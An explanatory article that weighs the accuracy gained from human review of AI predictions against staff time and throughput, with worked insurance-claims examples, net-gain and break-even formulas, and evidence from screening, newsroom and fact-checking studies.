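# Net benefit of human review of AI predictions: accuracy gained against staff time and throughput

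## Human review of AI predictions and what it uses up

In human review of AI predictions, a person checks an AI system's estimate before, or sometimes after, an organisation acts on it. Radiologists look again at scans that software has marked suspicious. Clinicians at health insurers check treatment requests that software would refuse, and reporters read AI-written summaries of their articles before publication. Organisations usually do this because AI systems make mistakes that a person may catch. But reviewers are paid staff who usually have other work and can check only one case at a time, so checking one case often delays another. Whether review is worth keeping depends on how many errors it removes and on what the organisation gives up to remove them.

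### Predictions, errors and loss

The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) define a prediction as an estimate of an unknown value from known ones, so a prediction need not concern the future. In breast screening, the known values are the pixels of a mammogram, and the unknown value is whether the woman has cancer. For an insurer, the known values are a claim and its supporting papers, and the unknown value is whether the claim meets the rules for payment. A person or another piece of software then has to turn the prediction into a decision, such as calling the woman back or paying the claim. Most human review happens after the prediction and before the decision. If software applies an AI's recommendation automatically, the European Commission counts the recommendation as a decision.

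An error is a mismatch between the prediction and the truth, which can take a long time to establish. Screening staff may learn that they missed a cancer only when the woman falls ill. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, a Swedish trial published in January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues therefore counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled scan.

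Loss measures error on a task, so lower is better. In the usual set-up, described by Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, each case gets a penalty that depends on how the prediction compares with the truth, and the loss combines the penalties over a set of cases. In the simplest version, a right answer scores 0 and a wrong one scores 1, so the average is the share of cases predicted wrongly. For quantities, such as the length of a hospital stay in days, a common penalty is the square of the difference between prediction and truth. An organisation can also penalise some errors more than others. A screening programme has good reason to give a missed cancer a larger penalty than a needless second appointment, because the missed cancer does more harm.

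People working on the same system may disagree about what the penalty for an error should be. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running AI systems in practice, notes that technical teams may judge correctness by statistical performance over a whole population, while business staff may look at whether individual outcomes cross the thresholds they work with. The two groups could therefore disagree about whether the same reviewer had improved anything, so the organisation has to settle the penalty before it measures the benefit of review.

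### The forms of review

The most familiar form of human review is approval of every case, in which a person accepts, changes or rejects each AI output before it takes effect. In *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, Trattner (2026) describes roughly this process at the Norwegian newspaper VG. An AI model suggests a headline and search terms for each new article, and a second model checks the first model's work. Then the journalist checks the suggestion, and in some newsrooms an editor does too. Reviewing every case takes staff time that grows with the volume of work. A better AI does not automatically reduce that time, because the reviewer still has to open each output to find the bad ones. Each case also has to wait for a reviewer. Trattner, whose research centre receives funding from some of the newsrooms involved, asked three Norwegian news organisations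 what their human checkers cost, and none had measured it.

Having two people judge the same case takes a second expert's time, and resolving their disagreements takes more. Breast screening has long worked this way without AI. In double reading, two radiologists review each mammogram, as Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) explains. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, recommends something similar for automated decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights. Under the "4 eyes" principle in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), more than one person oversees such a decision independently. If they disagree, the checklist provides for a documented tie-breaker and, where necessary, a referral to senior management, so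 the hardest cases can also take up the time of the most highly paid staff.

Escalation of doubtful cases is a kind of selective review: the organisation acts automatically on most outputs and sends only some to a person. *LLM Performance Predictors*, a study of content moderation, gives a clean version of the rule. In *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) a separate model scores how likely the AI's answer is to be right, and any case that scores below a set level goes to a human moderator. Four things can then happen:

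- The system trusts a right answer, and the organisation spends no reviewer time.
- The system trusts a wrong answer, and the error goes out into the world.
- The system escalates a right answer, and the moderator's time buys nothing.
- The system escalates a wrong answer, and the moderator's time buys a correction, provided that the moderator notices the error.

The study calculates the cost of the moderators' work as their total review time multiplied by their hourly rate. This is a reasonable start, but it leaves out the time everyone else in the queue spends waiting.

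An AI prediction can be sent for human review because of what it recommends, as well as because it is in doubt. US health insurers, for example, treat approvals and refusals differently. CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), a notice from the agency that runs Medicare, reports that some private Medicare plans approve treatments almost instantly where the clinical criteria are very clear. A physician or another qualified professional must review any refusal based on medical necessity before the plan issues it. Clinicians therefore spend their time on requests the plan means to refuse, and those requests wait longer for a decision.

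The Swedish screening trial combined escalation with the second opinion. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination, and a second radiologist read those that scored 10.

Escalation fails when an AI makes a wrong prediction without flagging it as uncertain, because the people who review escalated cases never see that prediction. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that automated systems often cannot reliably assess the limits of their own competence, so organisations cannot assume that these systems will escalate every case they would get wrong.

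A service can also audit its decisions after making them. Auditors draw a sample, work out the right answer in each case, and estimate how often the service errs. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing guide for companies, recommends a statistically representative sample of all outputs, whatever score the automated checks gave them, because those checks may miss whole kinds of failure. The EDPS checklist gives a tenth of all decision logs as an example of a sampling rate, and calls for the sample to include different outcomes, such as approvals and refusals. An audit need not delay any case, but it doesn't help someone whose claim an insurer has wrongly refused unless the insurer reopens the file. It takes up the auditors' time and some of other staff's, because auditors can check only what has been recorded.

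A single service may use several of these forms of review at once. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe a hospital where software checks head scans for bleeding. A radiologist corrects the output for individual patients, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a slow decline in the AI's accuracy as conditions change.

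Some costs of human review don't belong to any particular case. The EDPS checklist includes training on known failures, a cap on each reviewer's workload per shift, rest periods after demanding decisions, and regular tests of how well staff decide without the AI. It also says that people on oversight duty should not do other tasks at the same time. All of these measures take paid hours. Ferrario and colleagues group all such costs as the "cost of interaction", which includes second opinions, audits, documentation, escalation procedures and reduced throughput. An organisation can measure this cost in minutes, staff-hours or money, but it should Include the less visible parts as well as the reviewer's time at the desk.

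### AI alone, human alone, and the two together

To judge a form of review, an organisation needs to know the loss when the AI acts alone, when a person works without the AI, and when the two work together under that form of review. The kind of cases and the penalties need to be the same in all three.

Measuring the benefit of human review requires comparing people who use the AI with both the AI alone and the same people working without it. If a hospital finds only that its doctors make fewer errors with an AI than without it, it has shown that the AI helps the doctors, but the software alone might have made even fewer errors. If a study shows only that reviewers improve on the AI's predictions, the same people might have done better without seeing its output.

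A person and an AI are complementary when together they make fewer errors than the better of the two alone. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, call this synergy. They compare three answers to each yes-or-no case: the person's unaided answer, the AI's answer, and the final decision. When the person and the AI agree, the final decision normally matches their shared answer and review changes nothing, so synergy has to come from the cases where they disagree.

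| Person unaided | AI | Final decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | right | The person corrected the AI |
| right | wrong | wrong | The person gave up a right answer and followed the AI |
| wrong | right | right | The AI corrected the person |
| wrong | right | wrong | The person overrode a right output |

A person and an AI together are more accurate than the AI alone if the person corrects its errors more often than they override its right outputs. They are also more accurate than the person alone if seeing the AI's output leads the person to fix mistakes more often than to abandon right answers. Complementarity, where the pair beats both, therefore requires a person who is sometimes right when the AI is wrong and can tell when that is the case. A knowledgeable reviewer who is poor at judging when to override the AI can leave the service worse off than having no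 reviewer.

People and AI working together do not necessarily outperform the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments, by MIT Sloan's count, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two combined. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone.

Complementarity is also a relative standard, so it is an odd goal on its own. As Ferrario and colleagues point out, an unskilled person and a poor AI can achieve it by performing better together than either does alone. But no team can beat an AI that never errs, however sensible the people are.

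Good evidence from a real service often covers only part of the comparison. In the Swedish trial, Gommers and colleagues found that screening with AI support detected a larger share of cancers than ordinary double reading, with no more false alarms and less reading time for radiologists. That is strong evidence for a screening programme choosing between those two options. But no group in the trial had AI reading the scans alone, so the trial didn't measure what the remaining human readers add to the AI, or whether that justifies their time.

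The choice of comparison changes the staff time attributed to review as well as the gain. At Bergens Tidende, a Norwegian regional newspaper, an AI writes a short version of each finished story, and the reporter who wrote the story checks it. The editor whom Trattner interviewed estimated that checking takes less time than writing the short version by hand. But the check only adds work when compared with publishing the AI's version unread. Both comparisons are legitimate, but a newsroom deciding whether to keep the check needs the second one.

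### What "a human in the loop" leaves open

Organisations often describe human review of AI predictions as having a "human in the loop". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the phrase is close to meaningless. A typical definition requires human input "at some level", which could cover a specialist who works through every file or a clerk who clicks a button. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the person has on the decisions, and what work has been done to show it.

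Human review sometimes has almost no effect. EDPS describes an algorithm that Polish job centres used between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into groups that received different levels of help. Advisers had the formal authority to change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to find supposed overpayments, staff were formally responsible for validating the debt notices, but performance targets rewarded volume and many employees processed the notices without proper review. Both services still had to pay their reviewers, even when the reviewers changed nothing.

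A reviewer may have good reasons to skim. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI systems that write software, describes skimming as a tradeoff between effort and benefit, because reading every change and running the tests takes far more effort than clicking approve. An approval given after a glance can look much like one given after a careful check. The guide adds that a workflow can include a person who sees too little, is brought in too late, has no practical way to check the work, or lacks the authority to stop it.

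The phrase is an equally poor guide to how much staff time review takes. The reporter at Bergens Tidende already knows what the story says and can quickly spot a bad summary. A colleague who has not read the story has to read it before judging the summary. Trattner thinks this difference largely explains why checking seems to take little time in that newsroom, while office workers elsewhere complain of losing hours to fixing AI-written documents. The evidence is thin because he is comparing one editor's estimates with surveys about longer texts, but the explanation is plausible.

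Human review can improve accuracy and still be a poor use of the reviewers' time. Ferrario and colleagues imagine a forensic laboratory that compares voices on robbery calls with voices from suspect interviews. The software is reliable on the kinds of recording for which the laboratory has validated it, the examiner is very good, and the two usually agree. Together they do slightly better than either alone, so this is complementarity by the definition above. But the examiner's time is scarce, and she must document each extra round of checking well enough to survive cross-examination in court, which delays other investigations and hearings. Ferrario and colleagues therefore subtract the time and effort spent on the interaction from the gain in accuracy, at an exchange rate that the institution must choose, before they count the collaboration as efficient. Their laboratory seeks the extra accuracy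 only where it takes little extra work.

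## The net-gain rule: accuracy gained per unit of review cost

Ferrario and colleagues write the trade-off between accuracy and effort as a formula. It uses three losses: L_H for people working alone, L_AI for the AI alone, and L_HAI for the two together. It also includes the interaction cost, c, and a threshold, λ (lambda), which is the smallest reduction in loss the organisation will accept per unit of that cost.

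### From a yes-or-no test to a net gain

The calculation starts with the test for complementarity:

L_HAI < min(L_H, L_AI)

The right-hand side is the smaller of the two separate losses. A pair passes whether it avoids one extra error in ten thousand cases or one in ten, however long it takes.

The next step measures the size of the improvement. Gross gain, written Δ (delta), is the loss of the better single party minus the loss of the pair:

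Δ = min(L_H, L_AI) − L_HAI

The idea of gross gain is older than the rule. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) calls it the "complementarity effect" and illustrates it with 25 decisions. The AI gets 13 wrong, the person 15 and the pair 9, so the gross gain is 13 − 9 = 4 errors. The largest possible gain is 13, if the pair makes no errors. If the pair can only choose between the person's answer and the AI's, it can remove at most 8 of the AI's errors, because the person is also wrong on the other 5.

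Ferrario and colleagues then subtract the cost. Hours cannot be subtracted from errors directly, so they first multiply the hours by λ:

net gain = Δ − λc

Review is worthwhile when the net gain is positive. Dividing by c gives the equivalent test Δ/c > λ. Here Δ/c is the reduction in loss per hour of review, and λ is the reduction per hour that the organisation demands, which cannot be determined by measuring the AI or its reviewers.

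The formula should include cost because it can vary greatly between collaborations that end equally well. In *From Task Success to Productive Success*, Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026) studied sessions in which people planned trips with an AI agent. They measured cost in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and gave the agent's tokens half weight because reading is usually faster than writing. Among sessions with top-rated results, cost ranged from 854 to 60,324 tokens, a roughly 70-fold difference.

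Imai and colleagues also subtract cost from quality, but they first rescale each by how much it varies between sessions on the same task. They don't have to choose a λ, but the rescaling still sets an exchange rate, in which one standard deviation of cost cancels one standard deviation of quality. That rate comes from the spread of the sample, not from what an hour is worth. It is good enough for comparing sessions, and their main findings held up under other weights, but an insurer deciding whether to employ reviewers needs a rate it can defend.

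λ is measured in units of loss per unit of cost. If loss is the share of cases decided wrongly and cost is in staff-hours, λ is in errors per hour. If an AI predicts hospital stays in days and the loss is the squared difference, λ is in squared days per hour, and few managers could choose a value in that unit. An organisation using the rule should therefore pick a loss that measures something it can weigh against staff time.

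Loss and cost also have to be either both totals or both averages per case. Ferrario and colleagues add up the cost over all cases, while researchers often report loss as an average per case. Dividing an average gain by a total cost gives a ratio that halves when the number of cases doubles, even if the reviewers work exactly as before.

Ferrario and colleagues draw the rule as a graph, with interaction cost on the horizontal axis and gross gain on the vertical axis. Each form of review is a point on the graph. A straight line from the origin with slope λ shows the gain that the organisation requires at each level of cost. Only forms of review above the line produce a net gain. A higher λ makes the line steeper, so a form of review with the same cost needs a larger gross gain to be above it.

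In Ferrario and colleagues' example, extra checking at a forensic laboratory is expensive and rarely changes an answer, so the laboratory would sit far to the right on this graph and barely above the horizontal axis. Its general reliability depends on peer review, proficiency tests and limits on which recordings the software may judge. The example includes no figures, so it illustrates the rule but doesn't test it. A full calculation would also have to include the staff time spent on peer review and proficiency tests.

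### A claims office

Suppose an insurer uses an AI to predict whether claims meet the rules for payment. The AI alone errs in 6% of claims, staff alone err in 8%, and the two together err in 4%. Checking the AI's answer takes 3 minutes per claim. These figures are invented, and the 3 minutes include only the reviewer's time, not audits or delay.

The pair makes fewer errors than either party alone, so it is complementary. The AI is the better single party, so the gross gain is 6% − 4% = 2 percentage points, or 0.02 errors avoided per claim. Each review takes three minutes (0.05 hours), so the gain per hour is 0.02 ÷ 0.05 = 0.4 errors avoided, or one error for every 150 minutes of checking. Over 1,000 claims, the reviewers avoid 20 errors in 50 hours.

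Whether that is enough depends on what staff time and errors cost. If an hour of staff time costs €60 and a wrong decision costs €200, an hour of checking has to avoid λ = 60 ÷ 200 = 0.3 errors to pay for itself. The reviewers avoid 0.4, so review is worthwhile. The net gain is 0.02 − (0.3 × 0.05) = 0.005 errors per claim, or €1 at €200 an error. This is the difference between the €4 of errors that review avoids on an average claim and the €3 of staff time it uses.

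If a wrong decision costs only €120, λ rises to 60 ÷ 120 = 0.5 errors an hour, and the same reviewers fall below it. Reviewing a claim costs €3 of staff time and avoids €2.40 of errors, a net loss of €0.60.

### The cost of avoiding one error

Health economists use the same test to decide which treatments a health service should buy. They divide a treatment's extra cost by the extra health it brings to get the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio. In the claims office, review costs an extra €3 a claim and avoids 0.02 errors a claim, so the ratio is €150 per error avoided. This is c/Δ, the inverse of the Ferrario ratio with cost measured in euros, so a lower figure is better.

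NICE advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments offer value for money. It compares the ratio with a maximum of £25,000 to £35,000 per quality-adjusted life year, a measure that combines length and quality of life. The insurer's equivalent of that maximum is the cost of a wrong decision. Health economists draw the same graph, but they usually put benefit on the horizontal axis and cost on the vertical axis.

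The €150 is also a break-even figure, because review saves the insurer money only if a wrong decision costs it more than €150. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, proposes reporting a break-even figure for claims that AI saves time, and acknowledges that it is the health economists' ratio with minutes in place of money and errors in place of health. In one of Lijo's examples, an AI tool saves 18 minutes a task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks. The break-even figure is 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes per error, so the tool saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix. Human review usually does the opposite, adding time and reducing errors, so it is worthwhile when the loss from an error exceeds the break-even figure.

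Lijo also calculates the break-even point for a real trade of this kind, using an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues on a consulting task they chose because the AI handled it badly. Consultants working without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some guidance on using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, so they would break even if each wrong answer took about 47 minutes to find and undo. The AI would be worth using on this task only if a consulting firm could do that in less time, which seems unlikely.

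A break-even figure has a practical advantage over λ because people who disagree about the cost of an error can still agree on what to do. A claims manager who puts that cost at €200 and a lawyer who puts it at €2,000 would both keep the review. But calculating the figure requires an error count. Lijo also looked at a trial in which doctors using GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case and scored 6.5% higher for their reasoning. A break-even figure couldn't be calculated for that trial because it reported quality as a score, not an error rate.

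An insurer can sometimes use the break-even calculation to rule out reviewing every claim before it has measured its reviewers' accuracy. If reviewers caught every AI error and introduced none, they would avoid 6 errors per hundred claims, and the break-even error cost would be €3 ÷ 0.06 = €50. So if a wrong decision costs less than €50, a three-minute check of every claim loses money however good the reviewers are. Actual gains can be much smaller. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a 2026 study of several kinds of task, combining human and AI judgments reduced the error rate by only 0.4 percentage points compared with the AI alone. At €3 a case, review with that gain would save money only if each error cost more than €750.

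If review doesn't improve accuracy, it isn't worth its cost, however expensive errors are. Lijo had an AI reviewer check 20 short financial briefs that a cheaper AI had drafted. The reviewer checked every line and corrected nothing, because the drafts contained no errors. A stronger model writing the briefs alone also made no errors. The reviewed version cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long.

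NICE uses a related figure for very uncertain inputs, the "switching value", which is the value at which the decision would change. NICE wants to know how far it lies from the best estimate. For the claims office at €200 an error, the decision changes if checking a claim takes more than 4 minutes, or if reviewers avoid fewer than 1.5 errors per hundred claims instead of the 2 the insurer estimated. Both values are close enough to the estimates that a small measurement mistake could reverse the decision.

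### Staff working alone also take time

The Ferrario formula counts the time a person spends working with the AI, but not the time a person spends working alone. Its baseline is the smaller of the person's loss and the AI's loss, and both measure only errors. This omission matters little in the claims office, where the AI has the smaller loss and takes almost no staff time, but it matters a good deal where people have the smaller loss.

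Suppose that the AI errs in 9% of claims, staff alone in 5%, and the two together in 4%. The gross gain is now 1%, measured against staff alone. With a 3-minute check, that is 0.2 errors avoided per hour, which falls short of the 0.3 required when an error costs €200. But staff who decide a claim without the AI have to read the whole file. If that takes 10 minutes, the full costs per claim are:

- €20 for staff alone, made up of €10 in errors and €10 in time;
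- €18 for the AI alone, all of it in errors;
- €11 for the two together, made up of €8 in errors and €3 in time.

The arrangement that fails the test is the cheapest by €7. It is faster and more accurate than staff working alone, but the formula still counts its three minutes as an extra cost.

This mistake can only make review look worse than it is. If the organisation has counted the whole interaction cost and chosen λ sensibly, review with a positive net gain is always better overall than either party alone, counting both accuracy and staff time. The formula measures the gain against the better party, so the gain over the other is at least as large, and including the time that staff spend working alone never reduces review's advantage. An organisation can therefore trust a pass when those are the only alternatives, but it should check the full costs before scrapping a review process because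 of a fail.

Researchers can easily leave out the cost of unaided work because they often have the unaided answers already. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which people estimated the sale prices of 12 houses, then revised their estimates with an AI's help. The analysis counts the cost of the revision but treats the first estimate as a sunk cost, one already paid that cannot be recovered. That is reasonable for old data, but an estate agency that copied the process would have to pay for both estimates.

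An earlier model does charge people for working alone. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, consider a person who can either accept the AI's answer or ignore it and solve the case. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses β points, and solving the case takes effort worth k points. (Bansal and colleagues write λ for this effort, which is a different quantity from the threshold.) The person should accept the AI's answer if its chance of being right is at least

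a − k/(1 + β)

where a is the person's own chance of being right. In one of their illustrations the person never errs, β is 1 and k is 0.5, so the cut-off is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. Even an infallible person should accept an answer that has an 80% chance of being right, because solving the case would cost more effort than the extra accuracy is worth.

This is the net-gain test applied to a single case. Solving the case is worthwhile if the accuracy gained, divided by the effort, exceeds 1/(1 + β). Here 1 + β is the total loss from an error, since a wrong answer forfeits the reward and incurs the penalty. The model weighs accuracy against effort correctly, but it assumes that the AI's stated confidence is accurate and that the person is equally good at every case. Neither assumption is safe in a real office.

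### When the pair does not beat both

Ferrario and colleagues define net gain only for complementary pairs, and many pairs never qualify. In the mathematical model of *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a pair is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone only while the AI's ability is within a certain range. The AI must be strong enough to help the person but weak enough that leaving the person out would reduce accuracy. The range narrows as the person and the AI rely on more of the same information, because the person in the model fails to allow for the overlap. An AI that keeps improving could leave the range even if its reviewers don't change.

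Yet an organisation outside that range still has to decide what to do, and it may have only two options. Private Medicare plans, for example, must have a professional review any refusal on medical grounds, so they cannot use AI alone for these decisions. Suppose the AI alone errs in 3% of such cases, professionals alone in 8%, and the two together in 4%. The pair is less accurate than the AI alone, so it is not complementary and has no net gain. But the plan can only choose whether its professionals use the AI, which would halve their error rate from 8% to 4%.

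Campagner and colleagues split complementarity into two conditions, that a person working with an AI beats the AI alone and that the pair beats the person alone. An organisation that cannot automate needs to know only whether the second condition holds, while the first matters to an organisation that cannot have people work every case from scratch.

Review can be the best choice even when all three arrangements are available and the pair is not complementary. In the insurer example, an error costs €200 and an unaided decision takes 10 minutes. If the AI errs in 6% of claims, careful staff working alone in 3%, and the two together in 4%, then the AI alone costs €12 a claim, staff alone €16 and the pair €11. Staff do worse with the AI than without it, perhaps because a quick check misses things that a full reading would find. The pair is still cheapest because the seven minutes it saves over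 staff alone are worth more than the accuracy it loses.

Ferrario and colleagues built their measure to judge whether complementarity is worth having, and it can do that. For choosing how to run a service, the safer method is to list every arrangement that is legal and practicable and work out the full cost of each:

full cost per case = (loss × cost of an error) + cost of staff time

The best arrangement is the one with the lowest total. NICE similarly asks for the expected total cost and expected health benefit of every option when it compares treatments. This method needs no rule for choosing the person or the AI as the baseline, and it works whether or not the two are complementary. But it requires the organisation to measure or estimate how long people take without the AI.

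### The last minute of review

The ratio Δ/c is an average over the whole review, so a review can pass the test even if some of its minutes cost more than they save. In the original claims office, reviewers spend 3 minutes on each claim and avoid 2 errors per hundred claims. Suppose the first minute avoids 1.5 of those errors, the second 0.4 and the third 0.1. At €200 an error, the three minutes are worth €3, €0.80 and €0.20 a claim, and each costs €1. The full review passes the test, but the second and third minutes lose money, and stopping after the first would double the net benefit from €1 a claim to €2.

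Judging a review by its average gain can also lead to dropping one that only needs to be shorter. If each error costs €120, the three-minute check loses €0.60 a claim. Its first minute avoids €1.80 of errors for €1, so a one-minute check gains €0.80 a claim.

Lijo's experiments with AI reviewers show this effect. Each reviewer checked a financial brief containing one planted wrong figure, and could look up a limited number of lines in the companies' accounts. With one lookup, the reviewers caught 32% of the wrong figures. With three they caught 48%, and with nine, enough to check every line, they caught them all. Lijo counted a lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 600. If 5% of briefs contain an error, checking every line takes 27 minutes and avoids an average loss of 30, so it just passes the net-gain rule. The first lookup takes 3 minutes and avoids a loss of 9.6, while the other eight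 take 24 minutes and avoid only 20.4.

These results come from one AI model on 25 faulty briefs at each level of checking, so they are weak evidence of how quickly people find errors. But the last six lookups found slightly more errors per lookup than the two before them, which shows that returns don't always fall steadily. A manager who lengthens a review minute by minute and stops at the first minute that isn't worth its cost could therefore stop too early. Comparing the full cost of several review lengths is safer.

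Here is that comparison for the claims office, with staff time at €1 a minute:

| Arrangement | Staff minutes per claim | Errors per 100 claims | Full cost per claim at €200 an error | Full cost per claim at €120 an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 6.0 | €12.00 | €7.20 |
| AI with 1-minute check | 1 | 4.5 | €10.00 | €6.40 |
| AI with 2-minute check | 2 | 4.1 | €10.20 | €6.92 |
| AI with 3-minute check | 3 | 4.0 | €11.00 | €7.80 |
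| Staff alone | 10 | 8.0 | €26.00 | €19.60 |

The one-minute check is cheapest at either error cost. Health economists reach the same answer with what NICE calls a fully incremental analysis. They rank the options by cost and drop any that costs more than another and does worse, which here removes the staff-alone option. Then they compare each remaining option with the next cheaper one, not with the cheapest of all. The first minute of checking costs about €67 per error avoided, the second €250 and the third €1,000. The €150 that made the three-minute check look acceptable was the average cost per error avoided over all three minutes.

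The insurer should count the cost of training reviewers when it decides whether to have review at all, but not when it decides how long a check should last, because training costs much the same whether reviewers spend one minute on each claim or three. If training and other fixed costs came to €1 a claim, the one-minute check would still gain €1 a claim if each error cost €200. If each error cost €120, the check would lose €0.20 a claim, and the insurer would do better to let the AI decide alone.

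## How much accuracy reviewers add or take away

In the claims office, reviewers cut errors from 6% of claims to 4%. This gain of 2 percentage points is the share of claims where they corrected an AI error minus the share where they changed a right answer to a wrong one. As an AI improves, reviewers have fewer errors to correct but no fewer right answers to change by mistake, so review that improves accuracy now can later reduce it.

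### Errors removed and errors added

Call the AI's error rate q. The catch rate, s, is the share of the AI's errors that a reviewer finds and corrects. The false override rate, f, is the share of the AI's correct outputs that a reviewer changes to wrong ones. On an average case, review removes qs errors and adds (1 − q)f, so

reduction in errors = qs − (1 − q)f

This is the improvement over the AI alone. It equals the gross gain whenever the AI makes fewer errors than staff working alone, as in the claims office.

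The insurer's AI errs in 60 of every 1,000 claims. If reviewers catch half of those errors, 30 remain. But the AI and reviewers together make 40 errors, so the reviewers must also wrongly override the AI on 10 of the 940 claims it got right. Their catch rate is then 50%, and their false override rate is 10 ÷ 940 = 1.06%.

If the insurer buys a better AI, which errs in 3% of claims, and reviewers work exactly as before, they catch 15 errors per 1,000 claims but still change about 10 right answers to wrong ones. The net gain is fewer than 5 errors avoided in 50 hours of checking, or 0.09 an hour. If an error costs €200, reviewers need to avoid 0.3 an hour to break even, so the three-minute check no longer pays. An error would have to cost about €640 for the check to break even.

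| AI error rate | Errors caught per 1,000 claims | Right answers spoiled | Errors left | Errors avoided per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 30 | 10.0 | 40.0 | 0.40 |
| 3% | 15 | 10.3 | 25.3 | 0.09 |
| 2.1% | 10.5 | 10.4 | 20.9 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 5 | 10.5 | 15.5 | −0.11 |

Review reduces errors only if qs is larger than (1 − q)f, or equivalently if q is larger than f/(s + f). For these reviewers, the cut-off is 0.0106 ÷ 0.5106, or about 2.1%. If the AI's error rate is lower than that, review would increase the insurer's errors as well as its staff costs.

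The cut-off depends only on the ratio of f to s. A reviewer who intervenes twice as often, and so doubles both rates, has the same cut-off. To lower it, reviewers have to get better at telling wrong outputs from right ones. If the AI's error rate is 3%, halving the false override rate would avoid as many errors as raising the catch rate from 50% to 67%. An insurer that tests its staff only on whether they spot mistakes would not detect the fall in false overrides.

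All this assumes that s and f stay the same when the AI changes, and there are good reasons to doubt it.

### Experiments on people who see an AI's answer

A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues compared people working with AI against people alone and against whichever of the two did better alone. It pooled 370 comparisons from experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, measuring differences in standard deviations because the tasks were scored differently. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the two. They outperformed people alone by 0.46 on tasks where people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI where it was better.

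In a study by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an illustration, people did two tasks with the same design, each with an AI that was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. The AI alone made 27 errors per 100 reviews and people with the AI made 31, so people must have changed at least 4 of the AI's 73 right answers to wrong ones, and more if they corrected any of its errors. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Errors fell from 27 per 100 for the AI alone to 10 for people with the AI, so people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors.

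Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves over the AI. This hypothesis fits both cases. It is also bad for review, because AI systems have improved a great deal since 2023 and must now be better than people at more tasks. The type of task mattered too. Human-AI pairs lost 0.27 on decisions between fixed options, which is what most review of predictions involves. They gained 0.19 on creative tasks such as writing, though that figure rests on only 34 comparisons and could be chance.

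Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think these experiments gave people too little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, they re-examined the same 74 papers and found that a typical experiment had one session, no practice and about 30 cases. Only 10 of the papers had conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. In those conditions, human–AI pairs scored 0.12 above whichever of the two did better alone, compared with 0.17 below in the other conditions, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. When the AI also explained its answers, pairs scored 0.30 above with feedback and 0.31 below without it. Explanations may help only reviewers who can find out whether the AI's answers were right.

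The evidence for feedback is suggestive at best, because no experiment in the set directly compared feedback with no feedback, and only 24 comparisons combined explanations with feedback. Many services also could not supply prompt feedback. An insurer, for example, may not learn that it wrongly paid a claim until months later, if ever.

In a large fact-checking experiment, people were told the right answer after every case and still misused the AI. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, had 1,501 Americans judge 30 statements each as true or false. Participants could search the web, earned a bonus for accuracy and saw how likely each statement was to be true according to GPT-4o, then a leading model. They were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% if they had simply copied the AI.

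Despite the near-tie overall, results differed widely depending on how confident the AI was. When it put the probability at 50%, and so was no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time. When it put the probability below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed it. Human judgement therefore stopped helping once the AI's error rate fell to about three in ten, compared with the 2.1% assumed for the claims office. By the formula, participants at that point were nearly half as likely to change a right answer as a wrong one. Trained claims staff should do better than laypeople on a website, but an insurer would be rash to assume a false override rate of 1% without measuring it.

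Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky attribute most of the problem to overconfidence. People gave about the right weight to the AI's probability but too much to what they had found out themselves. The researchers also estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, even the best division of statements between people and the AI would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving every statement to the AI.

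### Doctors and AI advice

Experts make related mistakes. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. With each X-ray, they saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer, because many chest conditions have no definitive test.

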